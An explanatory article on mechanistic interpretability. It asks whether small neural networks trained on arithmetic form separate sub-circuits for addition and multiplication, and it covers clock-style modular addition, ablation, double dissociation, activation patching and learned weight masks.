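# Separate sub-circuits for different arithmetic operations in small neural networks

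## Arithmetic in small networks, and what a separate sub-circuit would be

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. After training on enough solved sums, even a small network can correctly answer sums that were not among its examples, and if the examples include products, it can learn to multiply as well. Nobody programs a times table or a rule for carrying into the network, so nobody knows in advance how it will calculate its answers. A network that learns both operations might contain a separate adder and multiplier, each of which could be found and removed on its own, or it might use the same machinery for both.

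An engineer who designs a calculator chip decides in advance whether different arithmetic operations share parts. In a trained network, the operations can be fully shared, fully separate, or anywhere in between, and this can differ from one layer to the next. A sub-circuit is a subset of the network's units or weights that carries out one identifiable piece of its computation.

### Units, weights and layers

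The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function. Most of the arithmetic experiments use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one alone:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

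Without the kink at zero, any stack of units would reduce to a single weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of a and b equals a × b for all values of a and b.

A neural network's units are arranged in layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each number is usually represented by a row of inputs, with a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. The network gives each possible answer a score, and the highest score determines its output. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units that adds numbers from 0 to 22.

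A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence of symbols, or tokens, such as "5", "+", "4", "=". Each token becomes a list of numbers, or vector, which enters a channel shared by all the layers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, as an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes. There are two kinds of layers. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another. MLP layers are small multilayer perceptrons that work on each position separately. The transformer studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has just one layer of each kind, with four heads and 512 MLP units.

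### Why arithmetic

Every arithmetic question has a known answer, and researchers can often list every possible question. Many experiments use arithmetic modulo p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these and tested it on the rest. Researchers can therefore check a theory of how such a network adds against every possible input.

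The experimenter also chooses how the operations relate to each other, and operations that look different can be equivalent. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that if the numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. For p = 5, the powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. Every nonzero number is therefore a power of 2, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. For example, 4 × 3 is 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, which equals 2¹ = 2 modulo 5, and 12 divided by 5 does leave a remainder of 2. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses them to explain how a transformer multiplies. A network could therefore do both operations with one adder and a relabelling step, so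 failing to find a separate multiplier would not by itself show that the network was disorganised.

Other sets of operations overlap on purpose. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, train networks on a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), where computing the last could reuse the sum. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table that uses x/y when y is odd and x − y when y is even, and the networks learned it even though y both determines the operation and is one of its operands.

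On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, their networks only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Such a network has no part that computes the formula, so there is no point in searching for one.

### Specialisation, reuse and composition

Whether a network contains an adder is really several questions. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) distinguishes two of them. One is specialisation, or whether different operations rely on different weights or units. The other is reuse, or whether the network uses the same weights or units wherever it needs the same operation. A third question is composition, or whether the result of one operation becomes the input of another.

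A network can have any one of specialisation, reuse and composition without the other two. Suppose a network must compute a + b, c + d, a × b and (a + b) × c. If it has separate weights for each task and gets (a + b) × c from a memorised table, it is specialised, because sums and products use different weights, but it has learned to add twice and composes nothing. If it keeps the table but computes the other three with one shared set of weights, it reuses the same adder for both sums but isn't specialised, because those weights also multiply. Composition alone is stranger but possible. The network could compute (a + b) × c in two steps, using two general-purpose blocks that can each add or multiply, while computing plain sums with entirely different weights.

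If addition and multiplication use different weights, later training on one cannot spoil the other. Reusing the same adder saves data, since every sum in the training data trains it. Reuse should also help with unfamiliar inputs. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a multiplier that serves both a × b and (c + d) × e. The sums c + d cover a wider range than a and b do, so the multiplier is trained on numbers that a × b alone would never supply.

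It is also useful to examine weights as well as units, because two operations can pass through the same unit while using different weights into and out of it. The unit then does little more than carry signals. A transformer's residual stream does this on a large scale, since two sub-circuits may write to it and read from it without sharing any weights. Overlap among active units is therefore weak evidence of shared computation.

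Specialisation and reuse both come in degrees. A network's functional modularity is the degree to which its different functions depend on different parts. To establish it, one has to interfere with a part, for instance by removing it, and see which operations become less accurate, because a wiring diagram doesn't show which functions depend on which parts.

### What the design settles before training

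Before training, the experimenter has to decide how to specify the operation and where to read the result. These choices partly determine whether the network will have separate sub-circuits.

One common arrangement gives all operations the same output units and adds an input that specifies the operation. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, feed a transformer three tokens: a, a special token for the operation (the operator token), and b. Csordás and colleagues do the equivalent in a network that adds and multiplies modulo 100. Four decimal digits take up 40 inputs, two more inputs specify the operation, and 20 output units represent the two digits of the answer. The output unit for a final 7 has to activate for both 3 + 4 and 7 × 1. Such a design favours sharing, since both operations use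 the same number inputs and the same outputs. Unlike a single-operation network, it also needs weights that respond to the operator token and switch between operations. Those weights belong to neither the adder nor the multiplier, and removing them may well damage both.

The alternative is to give each operation its own outputs. Shi and colleagues present a pair of numbers and read the answers to all five rules at once, each from its own block of output units, so no operator token is necessary. But the weights that lead into the a + b block have no path to the ab block, so they are specific to addition even in an untrained network with random weights. Specialised weights in the last layer of such a network therefore reflect the experimenter's design, and only specialisation in earlier layers can count as something the network learned.

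A finding of separation or sharing is therefore more informative when the experimental design favours the opposite result. Csordás and colleagues chose their tasks on this principle. They test for specialisation with tasks that share inputs and outputs, and for reuse with a network that computes a + b and c + d on entirely separate inputs and outputs. In a feedforward network, signals pass through each layer only once, so two sums cannot use the same adder at the same time without interfering. Requiring both answers in one pass would therefore rule out reuse, so they present one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero.

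### Adding on a circle

It is easier to look for a network's adder if one knows what an adder made of weights could look like. One well-studied design, for addition modulo p, works like a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so the meeting ends at 300 + 90 = 390 degrees. That is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

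Nanda and colleagues set out how a transformer can do this with nothing but sums and products. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and likewise for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the pairs according to the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

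sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To choose an answer, the last layer gives each candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is a weighted sum of two values the network already has. Cosine peaks when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns, and for prime p that happens only when c equals a + b modulo p.

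Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes the pair (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine, which is the point at 103 degrees, two steps round. The table lists the scores for k = 1 and the other two frequencies modulo 7.

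| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but 1 and 3 score almost as high, and with a larger p the gap would be much smaller. Each frequency has different near misses, so adding the scores leaves one sharp peak. A network does not need every frequency for this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a comfortable margin. Nanda and colleagues found that their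 transformer relied on five of the 56 available frequencies. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed those five, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

Most of the MLP units in that transformer respond to a single frequency, as does each of the 512 hidden units in the network of He and colleagues. So even a network that only adds is divided into groups of units, one for each frequency. In a network that both adds and multiplies, distinct groups of units therefore count as separate sub-circuits for the two operations only if some groups handle addition and others handle multiplication.

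### More than one route, and often a late one

Networks do not all carry out this scheme in the same way. Zhong and colleagues describe a variant in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, as the Clock method does. They call it the Pizza because the averages fall inside the disc and the answer depends on which slice they land in. It fails when a and b sit opposite each other, since their average is then the centre, but using several frequencies can compensate for this. Researchers disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained models Zhong and colleagues released and found the same disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza one.

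Networks can use different numbers of units to carry out the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with a standard method and found that the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When they evened out the size of the learning signal that each unit receives, the figure rose to 254. The networks still used the same periodic computation, but test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. The size of a sub-circuit therefore depends partly on the training method, so it should be treated cautiously as evidence about the operation itself.

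The periodic solution also tends to appear late. Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97. It fitted the training examples within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to reach similar accuracy on the remaining examples. They named this delayed rise grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic mechanism builds up gradually before the rise, and that test accuracy jumps only when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removes what the network had memorised. They saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure, although Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) took multilayer perceptrons that had only just fitted their training sums and still had near-zero accuracy on new ones. He replaced each unit's weights with a clean wave of the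 same frequency and phase, and got substantial accuracy on sums outside the training set.

Whether a sub-circuit is found therefore depends on when in training the network is inspected. In the standard networks of Sager and colleagues, nearly all units contributed equally when the network first fit the training set, and the computation became concentrated in fewer units only during the long delay before test accuracy rose. A search for a compact adder at the start of that delay would have correctly found none.

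## How to test whether a computation runs through particular units

Saying that a unit "does addition" can mean that the unit is active whenever the network adds, that its activity encodes the answer, or that the network's output depends on it. Only the last claim is causal, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

Suppose a network has a unit that computes a + b exactly, but the weight from that unit to the output is zero. The answer can be read from the unit's activity, yet removing the unit would not change the network's answers. Suppose another unit outputs 5 on every question, and the output layer subtracts 5 to compensate. That unit's activity carries no information about any sum, but removing it would make every answer 5 too low.

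To test whether chosen units carry the answer, researchers often train a probe, a small extra network that predicts the answer from those units' activity while the original network stays frozen. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the units' activity and see what happens to the output.

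### Clusters in the wiring

Looking for modules in the wiring cannot replace interventions, because a network can have structural modularity without functional modularity, or the reverse. A network has high structural modularity if its units fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure, Q, compares this clustering with that of a randomly connected network.

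Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into one another over several time steps, out of two modules of 25 units each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. It had to recognise its own digit, but needed to know only whether the other digit was odd or even, so in principle the modules could manage with one bit of communication. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, then

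Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when the modules are fully connected and 0.5 when nothing connects them. Even with Q above 0.4, which means that fewer than one in nine of those connections exist, the modules specialised only weakly. Probing, ablation and a comparison of activity patterns all showed this, and all three measures rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's wiring into clusters lowered accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Because a cluster may not correspond to a function, Csordás and colleagues pick an operation first and then look for the weights it needs.

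### Two networks with the same double dissociation

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a unit, for instance by setting its output to zero. If the network then adds less accurately, the intact network probably depended on that unit for addition. A single ablation cannot show that the unit is specialised for addition, because addition may just be the more fragile operation, the first to get worse after any damage.

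A double dissociation rules this out. Removing one part harms addition and spares subtraction, while removing another does the reverse. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives speech as the standard example. Damage to Broca's area impairs the ability to produce speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs the ability to understand it.

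A double dissociation shows that two operations do not depend on exactly the same parts. It doesn't show that each has its own calculator, as two hand-built networks make clear. Both take whole numbers a and b, with a at least as large as b and a + b below 100, plus a flag s that is 0 for addition and 1 for subtraction. Network A has one unit for each operation:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 100s)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b − 100(1 − s))

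output = h₁ + h₂

When the flag is 0, the 100 makes the total in h₂ far below zero, so ReLU sets it to 0. When the flag is 1, the same happens in h₁. The network then outputs the value from the other unit. With a = 7 and b = 3, h₁ and h₂ output 10 and 0 for addition, and 0 and 4 for subtraction.

Network B works differently:

u₁ = ReLU(b − 100s)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 100(1 − s))

output = a + u₁ − u₂

Here the units output 3 and 0 for addition, and 0 and 3 for subtraction. The network therefore computes 7 + 3 or 7 − 3 at the output. The table shows the network's answers after different parts are removed.

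| Network | 7 + 3 | 7 − 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 10 | 4 |
| A without h₁ | 0 | 4 |
| A without h₂ | 10 | 0 |
| B, intact | 10 | 4 |
| B without u₁ | 7 | 4 |
| B without u₂ | 10 | 7 |
| B without the link from a to the output | 3 | −3 |

If the experimenter only marks answers right or wrong, removing the hidden units gives the same perfect double dissociation in both networks. But only A has a separate adder and subtractor. In B, u₁ and u₂ only set the sign of b, and one sum at the output serves both operations. The wrong answers reveal this difference, because A returns 0 for the damaged operation while B returns 7, the value of a without b. Removing the link from a to the output in B ruins both operations, but an experimenter who removed only u₁ and u₂ would never find this. It is therefore worth testing every part on every operation, and recording the wrong answers as well as counting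 them.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates the same problem in a chip whose design engineers fully understand. Jonas and Kording simulated a processor from early home computers while it ran three video games, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though those transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as forming part of an adder. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more meaningful if the processor could have repeated a single mathematical operation, which arithmetic networks come close to allowing.

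Damage can also affect two functions differently when they share one mechanism but rely on its parts to different degrees. In 1995 Plaut trained a network to map the spelling of words to their meaning. He gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones, so concrete words benefited more from the network's recurrent connections. *Commentary on Thomas* recounts that damage to those connections hurt concrete words relatively more, while damage to the feedforward connections hurt abstract words relatively more. A researcher following standard reasoning would have inferred a separate module for each kind of word.

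Chater concludes that double dissociation alone cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. The size of the effects is part of that evidence. If removing part of a network cuts addition accuracy from 99 per cent to almost zero and leaves multiplication unchanged, that part can contain little of any mechanism the two operations share. If accuracy instead falls to 60 per cent for addition and 75 per cent for multiplication, the operations may share nearly all of their mechanism.

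### What to put in a removed unit's place

Removing a unit by setting it to zero often gives it a value that it almost never takes. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this can push the network into states unlike any it normally enters. Accuracy may fall for that reason alone, so a drop doesn't prove that the unit was important. Mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average over many inputs, is less disruptive but can have the same problem. Resampling gives the unit the value it takes on some other input, which is at least a value that occurs naturally.

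*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a case where these methods give conflicting results. Yavuz tested 12 MLP units in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz had selected the units for the damage that zeroing them did. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin in favour of the right option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. But replacing the selected units' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. Their activity was nearly constant, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The model needed that steady signal, much as the imaginary network above needed its constant 5, but there was no evidence that the units held information about any particular capital.

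Mean ablation can mislead too. In network A, h₁ is 10 on 7 + 3 and 0 on 7 − 3, so its mean over the two questions is 5. Fixing h₁ at 5 gives 5 for the sum and 9 for the difference. Both answers are wrong, which makes h₁ look as if it served both operations. Zero is a better choice here because h₁ outputs zero whenever the network subtracts.

Resampling h₁ from another example of the same operation also works for network A. On 7 − 3, h₁ takes its value from another subtraction, where it is also 0, so the answer stays 4. On 7 + 3, it might take its value from 2 + 5, and the answer becomes 7. But if a subtraction received h₁ from an addition, h₁ would again appear to matter for both operations. So an experimenter who resamples units in a network with an operator token needs to keep the operation fixed. When two kinds of ablation disagree, the experimenter should first check the unit's usual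 values on each operation.

Resampling tells us more if the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately, a method called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs: a clean run on the original question, a corrupt run on an altered one, and a run on one question in which one part's activity is replaced with its activity from the other. Putting the corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary for the answer, while putting the clean value into the corrupt run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer.

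Patching can distinguish the two hand-built networks. Let 7 + 3 be the clean question and 2 + 5 the corrupt one. In network A, putting the clean value of h₁ into the corrupt run changes the answer from 7 to 10, so h₁ carries the whole sum. In network B, doing the same with u₁ changes the answer from 7 to 5, which is 2 + 3, so u₁ carries only the second number and the addition happens later.

### Keeping a part and removing the rest

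A part can be necessary for an operation without being able to carry it out. Removing u₁ from network B ruins addition, but u₁ alone cannot add. The retention test therefore removes everything except the claimed sub-circuit and measures what still works. If the sub-circuit consists of weights, a weight mask specifies which ones to keep. A separate round of training can find the mask while the network's own weights stay frozen.

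A test of a circuit should keep only the connections that belong to it. Circuit searches in transformers often select individual connections, or edges, between components, but some researchers then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of each selected component intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Much of the computation was running through connections outside the claimed circuit.

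Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) explain in *Break It Down* that if a network has a separate sub-circuit for one task, the sub-circuit alone should do that task better than the other (the retention test), and the network without it should do the other task better (the ablation test). If the network has entangled the two tasks, neither test should show a difference between them. Each test makes up for a weakness of the other, because a sub-circuit can pass the retention test even when a duplicate elsewhere makes it dispensable, and ablation can damage a task by removing only a small part of what the task needs.

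One way to remove a sub-circuit is to invert its mask, which zeroes every weight the mask kept and restores every other weight. Csordás and colleagues note that inverted masks are only suitable for studying weights that are entirely disjoint, and the weights in Network B are not. If its constants are left in place, addition needs the weights from b to u₁ and from u₁ to the output, while subtraction needs the weights from b and s to u₂ and from u₂ to the output. Both also need the weight from a to the output. (Addition doesn't need the weight from s, which does nothing when s is 0.) Inverting the addition mask therefore removes the link from a, and the network outputs −3 for 7 − 3. Subtraction fails the test even though the units and weights that set its sign are all intact.

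The remedy is to split the weights in the two masks into three sets: those that only addition uses, those that only subtraction uses, and those that both use. Li and Subramani (2026) do this with components of language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and ablate each set separately. In network B, removing the addition-only weights changes the answer to 7 + 3 from 10 to 7 and leaves the answer to 7 − 3 at 4. Removing the shared weight makes both answers wrong.

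### How much overlap is a lot

Two common measures describe how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number in both divided by the number in the smaller mask. In network B, the masks share one of the six weights that appear in at least one of them, so the IoU is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the IoMin is 1/3. In network A, the masks share no weights, so both measures are zero.

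IoMin is useful when the masks differ in size. Suppose addition uses 100 weights, and multiplication uses the same 100 plus another 300. The IoMin is 1 because addition has no weights of its own, while the IoU of 0.25 suggests a good deal of separation.

Both measures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two sets of k units are drawn at random from the same n units, each unit in one set has a probability of k/n of being in the other. On average, the sets therefore share k²/n units, which is a fraction k/n of each set, and their IoU is about k/(2n − k). With 128 out of 512 units, the expected overlap is 32 units, or a quarter of each set, and the IoU is about 0.14. With 460 out of 512, the expected overlap is about 90 per cent of each set, so two large masks can look almost identical even if they are unrelated. For sets of different sizes, k₁ and k₂, the expected number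 of shared units is k₁k₂/n.

These formulas assume that every unit is equally likely to be in a set. If both operations use far more units in one layer than in another, their sets will overlap by more than k/n for that reason alone. Calculating the chance level separately for each layer avoids this.

Even with the right baseline, overlap only measures where circuits are located. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten language tasks in five models and compared them by overlap and by how well one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits for tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, did not overlap much with one another. But they performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks like reasoning or recalling facts, a relationship that measuring overlap had missed.

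### Operations that share every unit

An operation may also depend on a combination of units rather than on any one of them. Suppose a later layer stores the two values from network A in a mixed form. Call this network C:

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

g₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

These units have no ReLU, so they can be negative. The network has a separate output for each operation:

output for addition = (g₁ + g₂)/√2

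output for subtraction = (g₁ − g₂)/√2

When the inputs are 7 and 3, both units are 7.07 during addition, and the output is 10. During subtraction the units are 2.83 and −2.83, and the output is 4. Setting either unit to zero halves the output, from 10 to 5 for addition and from 4 to 2 for subtraction. Ablating one unit at a time therefore shows no specialisation, because both units matter equally to both operations.

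During addition the two units, g₁ and g₂, are always equal, and during subtraction they are always opposite. Each of these patterns is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of unit activities, and an experimenter can remove a direction just as they can remove a unit. Subtracting the average of g₁ and g₂ from both units removes the pattern in which they are equal. Both units then become zero during addition, and the answer falls from 10 to 0. During subtraction their average is already zero, so the answer stays 4. Replacing both units with their average removes the opposite pattern instead, which leaves the addition answer at 10 and reduces the subtraction answer from 4 to 0.

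This example works only with separate outputs. A single output equal to h₁ + h₂ would be √2 times g₁, so removing g₂ would have no effect and removing g₁ would break both operations.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found trained networks that behave like C. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from neuroscience and compared two tasks that require different computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored double dissociation with an index that accounts for the harm to both the intended task and the other task. In networks with softplus units, a smoothed version of ReLU, removing individual units gave an index of 0.59. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the index was 0.00, and searching for a better assignment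 of units to tasks raised it only to 0.08. When they looked for directions instead, allowing any rotation of the units' activity, the index rose to 0.37. A more general linear transformation gave 0.47.

The type of unit can therefore determine whether separate functions line up with individual units, so a negative result from single-unit ablation is weak evidence of sharing. But a search for directions has far more candidates than a search for units, and may find a separation that only fits the examples used in the search, so Saha and colleagues measured the effects of removal on fresh data. Another safeguard would be to run the same search on two random halves of a single task, where it should find no double dissociation.

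### Comparison with random damage

Removing 100 units from a small network will probably do some harm whichever units they are. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit and containing the same mix of component types. They measure necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network

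Suppose a network is 98 per cent accurate when intact, 40 per cent without the circuit, and 70 per cent without the random set. The circuit's necessity is then (70 − 40)/98, or about 0.31. Using the full drop of 58 points instead would give about 0.59, almost twice as high.

A single random set may not be enough as a comparison. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations, which were the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. Among many random lesions, a few will happen to hurt addition more than multiplication and a few will do the reverse, so someone who picks out one of each has a double dissociation. It is better to remove many random sets, find where the claimed sub-circuit falls in the resulting distribution, and test the units on different questions from those used to choose them.

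Comparing the selected units with random sets doesn't reveal every problem. The 12 units that Yavuz selected passed this control easily, and only resampling showed that they carried no detectable information about the particular question.

### Spare parts and rival circuits

Ablation can also make an important part look useless when another part does the same job. Suppose a network contains two copies of an adder, and each supplies half of every candidate answer's score. Removing one copy halves all the scores without changing which is highest. Each copy therefore seems dispensable, although the network cannot add if both are removed. Some language models also have backup attention heads that are largely inactive until an experimenter removes the main ones. Experimenters can detect such redundancy by removing parts in groups as well as one by one.

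If the group is small, one can test every combination of its units. Yavuz did this in three language models with groups of 12 units, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. The questions took two steps to answer, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Giving all 12 units their values from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no units in common could each produce this preference alone, so the full group was not indispensable. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores of the two answers, without checking what text the model would produce.

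The same ambiguity appears in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, or addition modulo 2, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible sub-circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as more than 500 different arrangements of logic gates. They repeated the search in networks of various sizes, and none had exactly one such explanation.

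Méloux and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for networks that learn several operations. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. They had expected a network trained on more functions to use its units more efficiently, which would leave fewer alternative explanations.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for different circuits that do the same task. In their main example, the language model GPT-2 has to prefer the correct one of two names. They searched for a set of edges that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for using the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each answered every question correctly. They shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1 per cent, which Chen and colleagues describe as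 close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so the overlap was very small but about twice the chance level.

Removing the first circuit left more than nine tenths of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names. So the second circuit could do the task in isolation but did not do it in the full network when the first was missing. Perhaps the 96 shared edges were especially important, or perhaps the other remaining edges interfered. The search may also have assembled a route that the intact network hardly uses. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid realisations, and that researchers should stop calling such a circuit *the* mechanism for a task.

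Finding different weights for addition and multiplication is weaker evidence for separate circuits than it looks, because the difference may come from the search method rather than the operations. Li and Subramani applied two search methods to the same tasks in language models. The circuits that the two methods found for a single task had an average IoU of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task.

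Bayat Makou and colleagues call the resulting mistake phantom specialisation. They gave five language models a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and searched for circuits separately for tokens of different frequencies. Three searches per condition produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, as if the models had separate machinery for each, but edges found for one frequency also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

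Different searches may find different circuits for the same operation, so one can search for the addition circuit several times and measure how much the results overlap. A difference between the addition and multiplication circuits is evidence of specialisation only if they overlap less than two addition circuits do. One should also test each circuit on both operations, because a circuit that adds and multiplies equally well is not specialised. To claim that a circuit is the network's only adder, one has to rule out the alternatives. Uniqueness is less important if the aim is practical, since, as Méloux and colleagues point out, an explanation can be useful for prediction or control even if others fit equally well. For example, disabling addition while preserving multiplication requires only one sub-circuit whose removal has that effect.

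It also helps to try the method on a network known to have separate parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs after another. Direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. In those models, the circuit search found differences in function as well as in structure, so its failure to find them for common and rare tokens was not just due to a lack of sensitivity.

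## Addition and multiplication separated by learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues trained a single network to add and multiply, then searched it for the weights that each operation needs. They say no earlier method had identified modules by function. They found partly separate weights for the two operations. But a network that had to learn addition twice, with different inputs and outputs each time, learned two adders that shared few weights. So the difference between adding and multiplying may not explain why their weights were partly separate.

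### Learning which weights to keep

A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible sub-circuits, which is too many to test one by one. So Csordás and colleagues find the mask by gradient descent, the same process of small corrections that trains the network.

They freeze the trained weights and give each one a new adjustable number, its logit l. The logit sets the probability that the mask keeps the weight:

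P(keep) = σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half. Every logit starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9, so the search begins with a nearly complete network and removes weights.

The mask has to consist of zeros and ones. Multiplying a weight by 0.3 would change the weight, and enough such changes could make the network compute something new. At each training step, a random draw therefore turns every logit into a zero or a one. Take two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute

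s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

If s is above 0.5, the weight stays for this step (b = 1). Otherwise it is removed (b = 0). This method, called Gumbel-Sigmoid sampling, keeps the weight with the intended probability σ(l). For example, if l is log 9, or about 2.2, then s is above 0.5 exactly when U₁ > U₂⁹. The average value of U₂⁹ is 1/10, so U₁ exceeds U₂⁹ nine times in ten.

The network then answers questions on one operation, such as addition, with each weight multiplied by its b. The logits should be adjusted to reduce the network's errors, but a tiny change in a logit almost never flips b, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using b to compute the network's answer and the slope of s to compute the correction. The correction is therefore approximate, but the approximation occurs only once on the path from the error to any logit,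 so it doesn't build up from layer to layer.

So far nothing removes a weight that is useless but harmless. Mask training therefore minimises

error on the chosen operation + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ)

The second term pushes every logit down at the same steady rate. A logit stays high only if the network's answers get worse without its weight. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little.

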